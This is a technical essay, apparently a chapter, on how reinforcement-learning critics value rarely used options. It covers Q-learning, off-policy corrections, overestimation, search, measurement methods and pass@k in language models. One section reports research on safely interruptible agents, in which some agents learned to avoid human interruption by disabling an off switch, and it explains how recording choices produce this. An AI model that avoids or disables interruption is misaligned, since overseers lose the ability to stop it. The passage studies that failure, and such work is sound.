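If the agent learns its goal at the start, its later values no longer average over goals. For example, if the request appears in the corridor, the critic can learn a separate value for each request, and when the request is for a hammer, closing the other two doors does not lower the value. Early information never hurts an optimal agent. In the hall with random payments, moving the screen to the corridor would raise the optimal value there from 0.75 to 0.78, because the agent could take the side room whenever all three doors paid less than 0.6. But once the agent has read the screen, it gives credit only to the best door.

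A language model's prompt usually specifies its task from the start. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) describes each training question as a separate decision process, with the same states and actions as the others but a different reward function. The critic's value for a prompt then includes only what helps with that question. It may still be uncertain which approach will work until the model tries one. Suppose its usual approach succeeds 60 percent of the time. When that approach fails, the model detects the failure and switches to another approach half the time, and the second approach works half the time. The fallback adds 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10 to the on-policy value of the prompt. It would add nothing if the model never switched.

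An option that helps only with goals outside the training mix gets zero weight in the average. If no training episode included a request for the drill, the on-policy critic would assign no value to the drill's door, however often users asked for the drill later. *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (2025) proposes one way to widen the mix. While an agent pursues its current goal, it uses a model of its environment to simulate pursuing other reachable goals that it will probably have later, and stores the results in its network. This helps only with goals that the simulation includes.

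The agent must also have the information when it chooses a door. If the screen is broken, or if it hangs in the corridor and the agent forgets the numbers before it gets to the doors, the hall is worth 0.5 however many doors it has. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, trained agents on eight navigation tasks in which they had to find and remember information. Agents that could use only their last two or four actions and observations did poorly on most of the tasks.

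When a signal arrives mid-episode, the value estimates can change at once. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes an agent that could satisfy its goal in any of three ways, one of which was to put a black pyramid near a yellow sphere. About two and a half seconds into the episode, the agent saw a yellow sphere, and its predicted value for that option rose sharply. This is a single illustrative episode, but it shows a learned value estimate responding to new information about an option the agent wasn't yet pursuing.

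### Critics that see more than the policy

Developers who train an agent in a simulator often give the critic the simulator's full state, including information hidden from the policy. They can do this because only the policy has to work after training, and it can make the critic's job easier. But a critic that receives only the state of the world has no record of what the agent has observed so far.

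Suppose the screen hangs in a small room off the corridor, and the agent reads it before half of its visits to the hall. An agent that has read the screen, and always follows it, gets 0.75 in the hall. One that hasn't gets 0.5. The doors and payments are the same either way, so a critic that sees only these learns an average of 0.625 for both cases. If training relies on one-step errors, reading the screen gets no credit. (Longer returns help, because they include the rewards that followed.)

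Baisero and Amato prove that such a state-only critic is generally biased, and that the value it is supposed to learn may not be well defined. In one of their tasks, the agent reaches a fork between heaven and hell, and can learn which side is which by first visiting a priest. The state-only critic had to give the fork the same value whether or not the agent had visited the priest. A critic that saw both the state and the agent's history learned a higher value for the fork after a visit, and only the agent trained with it learned to solve the task. The values this critic estimates, averaged over the states possible given a history, equal the history's ordinary on-policy value.

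*Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (Louette, Sánchez Roncero et al., 2026) proves that the critic can use the state and the policy's memory instead of the whole history, because the policy's future actions depend on the past only through that memory. In tests where one simulated drone learned to chase another, a state-only critic did as well as the memory-state critic in an open arena, but slightly worse when a wall could hide the other drone. How much a state-only critic hurts performance thus depends on how much the agent's success relies on remembered information. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst et al., 2025) extends the method to critics that see only part of the hidden state, and finds that a well-chosen part can work as well as the whole.

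Even an unbiased critic of this kind can be misleading about flexibility in a single episode. Suppose the critic already has the door payments, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, while the agent is in the corridor, and the agent will follow the screen when it gets to the hall. The critic correctly predicts 0.9, whether or not the second door closes. But the agent hasn't seen the payments, so closing that door costs it 0.083 on average. To get this figure from the critic, we would have to average the change in its prediction over many draws of the payments.

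## How off-policy learning and planning credit options not taken

An on-policy critic credits the right door only to the extent that the agent opens it. Off-policy methods can credit it in full while the agent keeps opening the middle door, and a planning agent can compute the door's value without having learned it. But many of these methods take a maximum over estimates, and when the estimates are inaccurate, the maximum also adds option value that doesn't exist.

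### Q-learning's maximum

After each step, Q-learning makes this update:

$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \hat Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_b \hat Q(s',b) - \hat Q(s,a)\,]$$

Take the agent that opens the middle door on 90% of its visits to the hall and the right door on the others. Suppose all its estimates start at 0 and α = 1, which is safe here because each door always pays the same. Three visits might go like this:

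| Visit | New estimate for entering the hall | Door opened | New estimate for that door |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | Middle | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Right | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | Middle | 0.5 |

On the third visit, the agent gets only 0.5, but the estimate for entering the hall rises to 0.8 because the update uses the highest estimate among the doors, whichever door the agent opens next. From then on the estimate stays at 0.8, however rarely the agent opens the right door, whereas Sarsa's estimate would settle around 0.53.

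In Q-learning, the agent's policy affects only which estimates get updated and how often. If the estimates are in a table, they converge to Q* as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink suitably. The policy doesn't have to become greedy, as it does with Sarsa.

The current policy may never open the right door. Trials of that door can come from an earlier policy, random exploration or another agent, but there must be some, because the estimate for an untried door stays at its initial value.

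A Q-learning estimate is therefore an accurate forecast of the agent's returns only if the agent starts acting on its estimates.

### Methods between the two values

Q-learning is a special case of a more general update, in which the target averages the next action values over some target policy π:

$$r + \gamma \sum_b \pi(b \mid s')\,\hat Q(s',b)$$

If π always takes the action with the highest estimate, the update is Q-learning. If π is the agent's current policy, the update learns Q^π, even from data that a different policy produced. In both cases, the learned value depends on the policy in the target.

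Methods that use whole returns have a harder problem, because those returns contain the choices of the policy that collected the data, called the behavior policy μ. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each return by π(a)/μ(a). Suppose μ is our agent's habit, and we want the value of a policy that opens the right door 90% of the time and the middle door 10%. Right-door returns get a weight of 9 and middle-door returns a weight of 1/9, so the average is

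$$0.1 \times 9 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{9} \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

This is exactly V^π for the new policy. But each weighted return is either 7.2 or about 0.06, so the average takes many visits to settle. The weights also multiply over successive decisions, so after ten decisions like this one the largest weight would be about 3.5 billion.

V-trace limits the weights. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, developed it for a system in which many copies of an agent collect data while a central learner updates the policy, so the data are usually a few updates old. V-trace caps each weight at ρ̄. With a table of estimates, it learns the value of a policy between μ and π:

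$$\pi_{\bar\rho}(a \mid s) = \frac{\min\big(\bar\rho\,\mu(a \mid s),\ \pi(a \mid s)\big)}{\sum_b \min\big(\bar\rho\,\mu(b \mid s),\ \pi(b \mid s)\big)}$$

For the two policies in our example, the cap has this effect:

| Cap ρ̄ | How often the evaluated policy opens the right door | Learned value of the hall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.65 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.725 |
| 9 or more | 90% | 0.77 |

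No setting of the cap brings the value to 0.8, because π itself sometimes opens the middle door. When the data are only slightly out of date, μ and π are similar and the cap makes little difference. V-trace's other cap, which limits how far later errors travel back, affects only the speed of learning. *Emphatic Algorithms for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that with linear function approximation, V-trace has the same stability problems as ordinary importance weighting.

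Many systems based on Q-learning use uncorrected multi-step returns because one-step updates pass rewards back slowly. An uncorrected n-step return adds up n actual rewards before taking the maximum. In the corridor, a two-step return for entering the hall already includes the reward behind the door the agent opened. This return averages 0.53, so it includes none of the extra credit for the right door.

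A related method, Peng's Q(λ), averages over returns of different lengths. Kozuno, Tang and colleagues prove in *Revisiting Peng's Q(λ) for Modern Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that, with a fixed behavior policy μ, it learns the value of the best policy among those that follow μ with probability λ at each step. For our agent, the learned value of entering the hall is then 0.8 − 0.27λ, which is below the side room's 0.6 when λ is above 0.74. They also prove that the method can reach the optimal values if the behavior policy gradually follows the greedy one.

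The alternative, which Watkins proposed in 1989, is to cut each return short at the first non-greedy action. This removes the bias but also most of the benefit of long returns. *Gated Q-learning* (Daley, 2026) instead multiplies the weight of later errors by a factor χ for each non-greedy action. In a random walk over 19 states, learning was fastest with λ = 1 and χ = 0.45. With those settings, our agent would learn a value of about 0.68 for entering the hall. The test covered only the first 500 steps, and Daley notes that longer training would favor Watkins's method, which has no lasting bias.

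### Replay and fixed data

Many off-policy agents keep their recent experience in a replay buffer and train on samples from it. With one-step Q-learning, an old record of the right door is as useful as a new one, because the door's reward doesn't depend on the policy that opened it. So the agent can keep crediting the door after it stops opening it. Once newer records replace the old ones, its estimate of the door's value stays in the network's weights, but the agent has no data left to correct that estimate if updates for other states change it.

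If the critic instead learns from uncorrected returns, it learns a mix of the values of the policies that filled the replay buffer. Suppose half the visits in the buffer come from the agent with the middle-door habit and half from a later version that opens the right door 90% of the time. The average return in the hall is 0.65, which is between the old policy's value and the new one's.

Offline learning from a fixed record can credit plans that nobody has carried out. Suppose that in some recorded episodes the agent enters the hall and opens the middle door, and in others it starts in the hall and opens the right door. Q-learning then learns that entering the hall is worth 0.8, even if no single episode includes both entering the hall and opening the right door.

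Taking the maximum is riskier in offline learning, because the learner can't try an action to correct its estimate. Suppose the record has no trials of the left door, and the network estimates the door's value at 1.0. The learner's value for the hall then rises to 1.0 and stays there.

Some offline methods therefore take the maximum only over actions in the record, which gives 0.8 for the hall. If the record contained no right-door trials either, they would give 0.5. The result is the optimal value of a smaller decision process in which the agent has only the recorded options.

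Implicit Q-learning, an offline method from 2021, approaches this maximum gradually. It fits a state's value to the values of the recorded actions, but gives squared errors a weight of τ when the estimate is too low and 1 − τ when it is too high. For a record of our agent's visits, the fitted value v satisfies

$$\tau \times 0.1 \times (0.8 - v) = (1-\tau) \times 0.9 \times (v - 0.5)$$

At τ = 0.5, v equals the on-policy value, 0.53. It rises to 0.65 at τ = 0.9 and 0.775 at τ = 0.99, and approaches 0.8 as τ approaches 1. A developer can therefore use τ to set how much credit a rarely used option gets, without changing the data or the agent's behavior.

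### Option value that comes from errors

Suppose all three doors are really worth 0.5, and the agent's estimates have independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ = 0.15. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three is usually too high.

To find out by how much, call the errors x, y and z. Whatever their order, the three distances between them add up to twice the distance from the lowest to the highest:

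$$|x-y| + |y-z| + |z-x| = 2(\max - \min)$$

The difference between two independent errors is Gaussian with standard deviation σ√2, and its average size is 2σ/√π. The left side therefore averages 6σ/√π, and the range max − min averages 3σ/√π. The errors are symmetric around zero, so the maximum is on average half of this range above zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(x,y,z)] = \frac{3\sigma}{2\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.846\,\sigma$$

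With σ = 0.15, this is 0.127, so the hall appears to be worth about 0.627 on average, more than the side room's 0.6. In about 58% of cases at least one door's estimate is above 0.6, so the agent enters the hall and gives up 0.1.

The 0.127 is the expected maximum minus the maximum expectation, the same formula that gave the value of learning before choosing. If the payments themselves varied this much and a screen displayed them, the hall would be worth 0.627. Here only the agent's estimates vary, so choosing the door with the highest estimate gains nothing.

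The error also gives individual doors false option value. If one of the three doors closes, the true value stays at 0.5 but the average maximum falls to 0.585, so the door seems to have been worth 0.042. With ten doors, the hall appears to be worth 0.731.

More trials help, but extra options spread the trials more thinly. *ADDQ* (2025) studies Q-learning on a simple problem with k equally good actions, and proves that after n episodes the overestimate is at least of the order

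$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k \log k}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where σ is now the standard deviation of the rewards. Each action gets about n/k trials, which accounts for the factor √k, and taking the maximum over k errors adds the factor √(log k).

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) shows that Q-learning can overestimate action values even in deterministic problems, because its estimates are inexact while the agent is learning. Bootstrapping then passes the overestimate back to earlier states, where taking the maximum again can increase it.

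### Double Q-learning

The overestimate arises because one set of estimates both selects the best action and evaluates it. Van Hasselt's double Q-learning (2010) keeps two sets and trains them on different experience. When it updates the first set, it uses that set to select an action and the other to evaluate it:

$$r + \gamma\, \hat Q_2\big(s',\ \arg\max_b \hat Q_1(s',b)\big)$$

If all three doors are worth 0.5, the first set still picks the door with the most positive error. But the second set's error for that door is independent and averages zero, so the hall's estimated value averages 0.5.

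When the doors differ in value, this method tends to underestimate the optimal value. Suppose two doors are worth 0.8 and 0.7, so the true optimal value is 0.8, and the errors are the same as before. The ordinary maximum averages 0.844. The first set picks the worse door about 32% of the time, so the double estimate averages 0.768. This is also an on-policy value, the average an agent would get by opening whichever door the first set ranked higher.

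The popular deep version, Double DQN, trains only one network and evaluates actions with an older copy that shares many of its errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. They trained a single network to output two sets of estimates, each using the other for evaluation. This reduced the overestimate in 42 games, improved performance in 47, and raised the aggregate score by 31%.

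Removing more of the overestimate did not improve performance further. With two fully separate networks, the estimates were often too low, and the aggregate score was only 23% above Double DQN's. Giving each network its own replay buffer lowered the estimates further and substantially harmed performance, possibly because each network then learned from less varied data.

Nagarajan and colleagues measured overestimation by comparing predictions with the returns the agent got. That is a good test of a forecast, but it doesn't separate false option value from real options that the agent fails to use, because either one makes the prediction higher than the return.

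Double Q-learning may not remove all of the bias, even with a table. *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) reports that it kept a small positive bias on a textbook example after converging. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) reviews other remedies, including averaging several sets of estimates. Actor-critic methods such as soft actor-critic commonly use the lower of two critics' estimates. With the errors above, a door worth 0.5 would then appear to be worth 0.415 on average, so taking the lower estimate can hide real option value as well as remove false option value.

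### Finding an option by search

An agent with a model of its environment can compute an option's value when it makes a decision. Suppose our agent's cached value for the hall is 0.53, and it knows what lies behind each door. If it looks one step ahead from the corridor, it uses the cached 0.53 and chooses the side room. If it looks two steps ahead, it finds that the right door is worth 0.8 and enters the hall, without any change to its network.

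AlphaZero, the program that DeepMind introduced in 2017 for chess, shogi and Go, combines such a search with learning. Its network has two outputs for each position: a probability for every move, and an estimate of the game's result. Before each move, the program runs many simulations. Each one goes down the tree of possible moves, and at every position chooses the move with the highest score:

$$\bar Q(s,a) + c\,P(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

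Here Q̄ is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of simulations, and c sets how widely the search explores. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates the result, and the program updates the averages along the path with this estimate.

The search therefore starts with the moves to which the network gives the highest probability, and shifts toward others if they turn out better. Suppose 100 simulations have passed through the hall, 70 through the right door, 25 through the middle door and 5 through the left. Their average value is 0.695, which is higher than the value of the side room. As the simulations concentrate on the right door, the average approaches 0.8. But if the network gave the right door a probability near zero, a short search might never try it.

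After each game, the program trains the move probabilities toward each move's share of the simulations, and the value estimate toward the game's result. In our example, the network would learn to open the right door 70% of the time. Used without search, it would get 0.695 in the hall. But if the searching agent always opened the door with the most simulations, its episodes would end with 0.8, and the network would learn a value of 0.8.

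The value output caches an on-policy value for a policy that includes the search, so it can be too high for the network alone. The gap between the two policies was large in AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. DeepMind reported an Elo rating of 5,185 for the full program and 3,055 for its network without search, a difference at which the weaker player almost never wins.

Training stores only part of what search can find, and the stored values are slow to adjust when an option becomes unavailable. An unusual position may also contain a good move that appeared in no training game. But search can't correct every error in the network. When it compares positions by their estimated values, it tends to favor overestimated ones, as Q-learning does, unless it looks far enough ahead to replace the estimates with actual results.

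### When the executed action isn't the chosen one

So far, the agent has always carried out the action it chose. Suppose instead that it has learned to choose the right door every time, but a supervisor makes it open the middle door on 80% of its visits. Its average reward from the hall is now 0.56. With ordinary Sarsa, the agent learns this value and moves to the side room. With Q-learning, it still values the hall at 0.8, so it keeps entering and getting 0.56 on average.

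Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied this difference in *Safely Interruptible Agents* because they wanted agents that wouldn't learn to avoid human interruptions. They treated an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's policy, and asked whether the agent would still learn to act as if nobody would interrupt it again.

In their counterexample for Sarsa, the agent can stay in one state for a reward of 0.9 per step, or move back and forth between two states for a reward of 1 per step. With γ = 0.5, these plans are worth 1.8 and 2. But the supervisor can interrupt the agent in the second state, and the agent then loses that step's reward. When this happens at least half the time, moving back and forth is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay in the first state, where it is never interrupted. Q-learning still learns that moving back and forth is worth 2.

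The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. A supervisor who always interrupted the agent in the same place could prevent this, so Orseau and Armstrong let the probability of interruption approach 1 only slowly. They also modify Sarsa so that, after an interruption, its target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the supervisor imposed.

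Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested the prediction with neural networks in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. An agent had to cross a square where it had a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the episode. It could prevent this by taking a longer route over a button. A2C, an on-policy actor-critic method, learned to use the button, while Rainbow, an extended form of deep Q-learning, did not.

Rainbow's result depended on the program storing the action that the agent was forced to take during an interruption. If the program had stored the action the agent proposed instead, moving forward would have appeared to fail half the time. Q-learning would then have taken the interruption into account as part of the environment.

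In another gridworld, drinking whisky gave a reward of 5 but made 90% of the agent's later moves exploratory, so it took much longer to reach gold worth 50. Rainbow drank the whisky because its values wrongly assumed that it would walk straight to the gold afterwards. When Leike and colleagues replaced only Rainbow's update rule with Sarsa's, the agent learned to avoid the whisky. They had already turned off Rainbow's usual multi-step returns, because with three-step returns Rainbow also quickly learned to avoid the whisky.

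These results seem to show that on-policy methods take interruptions into account and off-policy methods ignore them. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, proved that the label doesn't settle the matter. Sarsa's target needs a next action, and when a supervisor can change actions, there are two candidates:

| Method | Next action in the target | Value it learns |
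| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | The one with the highest estimate | Q*, as if nobody changed the actions |
| Virtual Sarsa | One drawn from the agent's own policy | The same Q*, if the policy becomes greedy |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one actually executed | The value of the executed behavior |

Both forms of Sarsa are on-policy. The convergence proofs assume that values are stored in a table and that every action is tried an unlimited number of times. For Empirical Sarsa, they also assume that a stable solution exists, which isn't always true.

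In Langlois and Everitt's experiments, the methods that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and those that avoided the whisky disabled the switch. A designer can get the right behavior in both cases by choosing which actions to record. If the data record the actions the agent intended when the whisky made it move randomly, the randomness becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning learns that drinking makes the gold harder to reach. If the data for the off switch record the forced actions, Q-learning continues to value the route as if the agent could always complete it.

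## Measuring how much option value a trained agent has cached

The training method tells us which values a critic should approach, given enough data. To find out how much option value a particular critic contains, we have to measure it. The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the policy. Pick states where a valuable option is open and the agent is able to use it, but the policy usually passes it over.
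2. Start many episodes from each state and average the returns, which estimates V^π.
3. Compute the best achievable return with a planner, or train a second agent to get as much reward as it can from that state. This gives V*, or a lower bound on it.
4. Read off the critic's estimate.
5. Remove the option, repeat steps 2 to 4, and record how far each number moves.

The choice of states matters because a policy that already acts optimally has V^π = V*, so we can't tell from the critic's estimate which of the two it has learned. To check whether the agent can use the option, we can start it just after the first step, as Zhou and Li did by giving their model the beginning of a solution.

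The returns in step 2 need to use the same discounting and bonuses as the critic's training targets, and to be averaged over enough episodes. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the agent succeeds about half the time, it takes about 2,500 episodes to get the standard error down to 0.01.

Planners give exact answers only in small or fully simulated environments. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a planner to grade a language model in FrozenLake, a grid game. They computed the exact Q* of each action for the number of turns remaining, then sampled 16 actions in each state from the model before and after reinforcement learning. The trained model's actions had the higher average Q* in only 42.8% of states, even though it did better over whole games. Both can be true because the gap between V* and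 V^π adds up losses along the agent's own path, and half the test states came from the untrained model's games. The trained model was also better at recovering from errors, choosing the better action in 65.7% of states after the researchers inserted a mistake.

A second trained agent is a less reliable standard than a planner. If it also has not learned to use the option, closing the option will seem to have no effect on value.

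### What each hypothesis predicts

Take the agent that opens the middle door on 90% of its visits to the hall and the right door on the others. Suppose its training also included halls with one door closed, in equal proportions, and that it keeps its habit among whichever doors are open. With the right door closed it always takes the middle one, and with the middle door closed it always takes the right one. The critic's estimates for the hall would then be:

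| What the critic has learned | All doors open | Right door closed | Middle door closed | Left door closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V^π | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| V* | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One average for every hall | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Closing the right door lowers an on-policy estimate by 0.03 and an optimal one by 0.30. Closing the middle door raises the on-policy estimate by 0.27, because it forces the agent to use a better option, but doesn't change the optimal estimate. Closing the left door, which is a control, shouldn't change either estimate, so any fall indicates error, including false option value from taking a maximum over noisy estimates.

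A real critic will probably land somewhere in between. If Δ is the amount by which a number falls when we remove the option, we can express the critic's position as

$$\kappa = \frac{\Delta \hat V - \Delta V^\pi}{\Delta V^* - \Delta V^\pi}$$

κ is 0 for an accurate on-policy critic and 1 for an accurate optimal one. If the estimate fell by 0.10 when the right door closed, κ would be 0.07/0.27, or about 0.26. An error that raises every estimate by the same amount cancels out, which is the main reason for removing the option instead of comparing the three original numbers.

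Neuroscientists have looked for the same difference in dopamine neurons, whose firing resembles the TD error δ. Morris and colleagues (2006) found signals that tracked the value of the action the animal then chose, as in Sarsa. Roesch and colleagues (2007) found signals that tracked the value of the better available action, as in Q-learning. *Striatal dopamine ramping may indicate flexible reinforcement learning with forgetting* points out that the two results come from different species and may concern different groups of dopamine neurons. More recent data, from *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice*, clearly favored Sarsa. The two methods differ most on trials where the animal picks the action with the lower learned value, which is also why our procedure looks for options that the policy passes over. The answer may also depend on when the signal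 is measured. In *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards*, only the later part of the response to a cue depended on the animal's choice.

### Errors that can look like option value

Critics can be badly wrong even when their training seems to have gone well. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, tested critics for simulated walking robots on held-out states. The critics matched their training targets closely but missed the current policy's actual returns by about 50%. An error of that size could turn the hall's 0.53 into 0.80, its V*. The critics were still useful, since agents trained without one got just over a tenth of the reward.

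Language-model critics often get even the direction of a change in value wrong. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates V^π at several points in an answer by having the model finish the answer many times from each point. In one answer, the model falsely wrote that the only solution of sin² x = 0 is x = 0. This step lowered its chance of success by 0.992, but the PPO critic predicted a rise of 0.036. Over many such comparisons, the critic predicted the correct direction 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% at the end. *Hista and Numca* (2026) found that a PPO critic's estimates degenerate to the average reward for the prompt. Such a critic belongs in the last row of the table, and its estimate wouldn't fall if an option closed halfway through an answer.

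Some of this error may be lag. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) describes the critic's task as a tracking problem, because its target changes whenever the policy does. Suppose an agent that always took the right door has recently switched to the middle one. V^π is now 0.5, but the critic may still estimate 0.8, so an outdated on-policy value looks like an optimal one. We can check for this by keeping the policy frozen and continuing the critic's usual training on new episodes. If the estimate falls to 0.5, the critic was lagging.

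Lag doesn't explain all of the failure in language models, though. Wang and colleagues also trained critics for a fixed policy, and standard critics still got the direction of changes right only about 51% of the time. Leaving out changes too small to distinguish from sampling noise made little difference. Their design, which builds each estimate by adding up changes along the text, reached 53.9% on the clearer changes. I therefore wouldn't trust a removal test on a single state in current language models. We would need many states, with a control option for each.

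Another problem is that a hall with a closed door may look unlike anything the critic saw in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a PPO agent on CoinRun, a platform game where the only reward is for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. They compared the critic's estimates on 950 images, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. V^π and V* are both zero in a level without a coin, but the critic had learned from levels where the wall predicted reward as well as the coin did.

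When a critic's estimate doesn't change after we remove an option, the option may be worthless to the agent, or the critic may never have learned how its absence affects value. Closing options at random in some training episodes helps distinguish these explanations, and it may not take many episodes. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably.

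### A policy that doesn't follow its critic

Even if we measure the critic accurately, we may not learn what the agent will protect. In the original CoinRun experiment, the policy also failed to learn about the coin. When the coin wasn't at the end of the level, the agent usually ran past it to the end. To find out whether the policy and the critic had learned the same substitute goal, Langosco and colleagues replaced the end wall with one the agent could pass through.

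The critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been during training. The agent kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, whereas an agent that followed the critic's estimates would have stopped there or come back after passing through. The researchers conclude that the critic had learned to value being at the wall, while the policy had learned to move right.

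This is possible because PPO uses the critic only during training, to compute advantages for the actions the agent takes. The agent took no actions beyond the wall during training, so training didn't force the policy and the critic to agree about what to do there. Turner has cited the result as evidence that a trained policy and its value function disagree in practice. The experiment doesn't show how often they disagree in familiar states, where the updates do connect them.

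We should therefore also measure option value in the agent's behavior. In the corridor, we could vary the side room's reward and find the value at which the agent stops entering the hall. An agent that acts on accurate on-policy values switches at 0.53, and one that acts on optimal values switches at 0.80. If we repeat this with the right door closed, the change in the switching point is the option value that the agent acts on. This works only if the agent has trained with a range of side-room rewards and can see the current one.

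The behavioral test also works for agents without a critic, such as language models trained with GRPO. For these, we could also try to read a value from the network's internal states. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) shows that a model's internal states contain information about how much reward its answer will get, but not that the model uses this information to choose what to write.

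### Keys and chests

Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments looks at first like direct evidence of learned option value. An agent moved through a maze containing keys and chests. Each key opened one chest, and the agent was rewarded only for opening chests. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, but twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It sometimes tried to collect the keys displayed in its inventory at the edge of the screen.

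In training, keys were scarce and the agent used them to open chests. Losing a key would have meant one fewer chest under V^π as well as under V*, so an on-policy critic would also have learned to value keys. Although a key is an option to open a chest, valuing keys therefore doesn't show that the agent learned to value open options for their own sake, whether or not it would use them.

The test doesn't distinguish the two hypotheses either. A spare key is worth nothing under V* or V^π, and fetching it delays the reward from the remaining chests. The agent's behavior was therefore wrong by both standards, and it probably carried over a habit that was rewarded in training.

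*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a later version of the environment, with 3 keys and 10 chests in some levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in others. The levels with many keys distinguish an agent that wants chests from one that also wants keys, but our question is whether the critic has learned V^π or V*. To separate those, we would need a kind of key that the agent could use to get reward but rarely did in training. For example, a red key might open a valuable chest at the far end of the maze, where the agent seldom goes. A critic whose estimate rose by the chest's full discounted value whenever the agent held a red key would be evidence of optimal option value.

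### One attempt and many attempts

With language models, we usually can't list the options, let alone close them one at a time. A rougher measure of unused ability compares pass@1, the success rate in one attempt, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, pass@1 is V^π at the prompt. V* isn't much use for comparison because it is 1 for almost any problem that some text answers correctly. Pass@k is more informative because answers that the model almost never writes barely raise it.

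If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula as for the provers that keep their best attempt. A success rate of 0.2 per attempt rises to 0.83 over eight attempts if a perfect checker picks out the correct answer.

Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different amounts of unused ability. If a model solves each problem on 20% of attempts, its pass@8 is 0.83. If it always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest, its pass@8 is still 0.2.

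In practice, researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that k answers drawn from the sample would include a correct one:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 3 correct answers out of 16, this gives 0.90 for k = 8. Putting 3/16 into the simpler formula gives 0.81, and that formula underestimates on average.

The perfect checker is a strong assumption. Random guessing on a question with four choices has a pass@8 of 0.90. In mathematics, a model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, so *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an answer only if its reasoning is also correct.

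This matters for a debate about what reinforcement learning does to a model's abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The researchers also checked some of the hardest problems by hand. For most of those the original model solved, at least one of its correct answers had valid reasoning. But with the stricter measure from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, a trained 32-billion-parameter model kept its lead over the original.

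Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, measured the crossover for a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics:

| Attempts (k) | Before training | After GRPO | After GRPO with anchoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 29.0% |
| 4 | 22.4% | 36.8% | 42.9% |
| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% | 58.0% |
| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% | 67.9% |
| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 73.0% |

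The overall loss at 256 attempts is small, but the loss on problems the original model rarely solved is large. In a separate set of problems, Zhou looked at those that the original model solved in fewer than one attempt in ten but could often solve within 256. Pass@256 on these fell by 39 percentage points. Zhou attributes the loss to rare successes dropping out of the training data. The anchored version prevented this loss. When eight attempts by the original model all fail on a problem, this version replaces the usual update with a penalty for moving away from that model.

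With ordinary GRPO, the gap between pass@256 and pass@1 narrowed from 58.9 to 43.2 points, almost entirely because pass@1 rose. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), the gap also narrowed late in training, but mostly because pass@256 fell, from 75.2% to 70.6% between the 5th and 20th passes through the data. Pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% over the same period. A smaller gap can therefore mean that the model has learned to use an ability or that it has lost one, so we need to know both rates.

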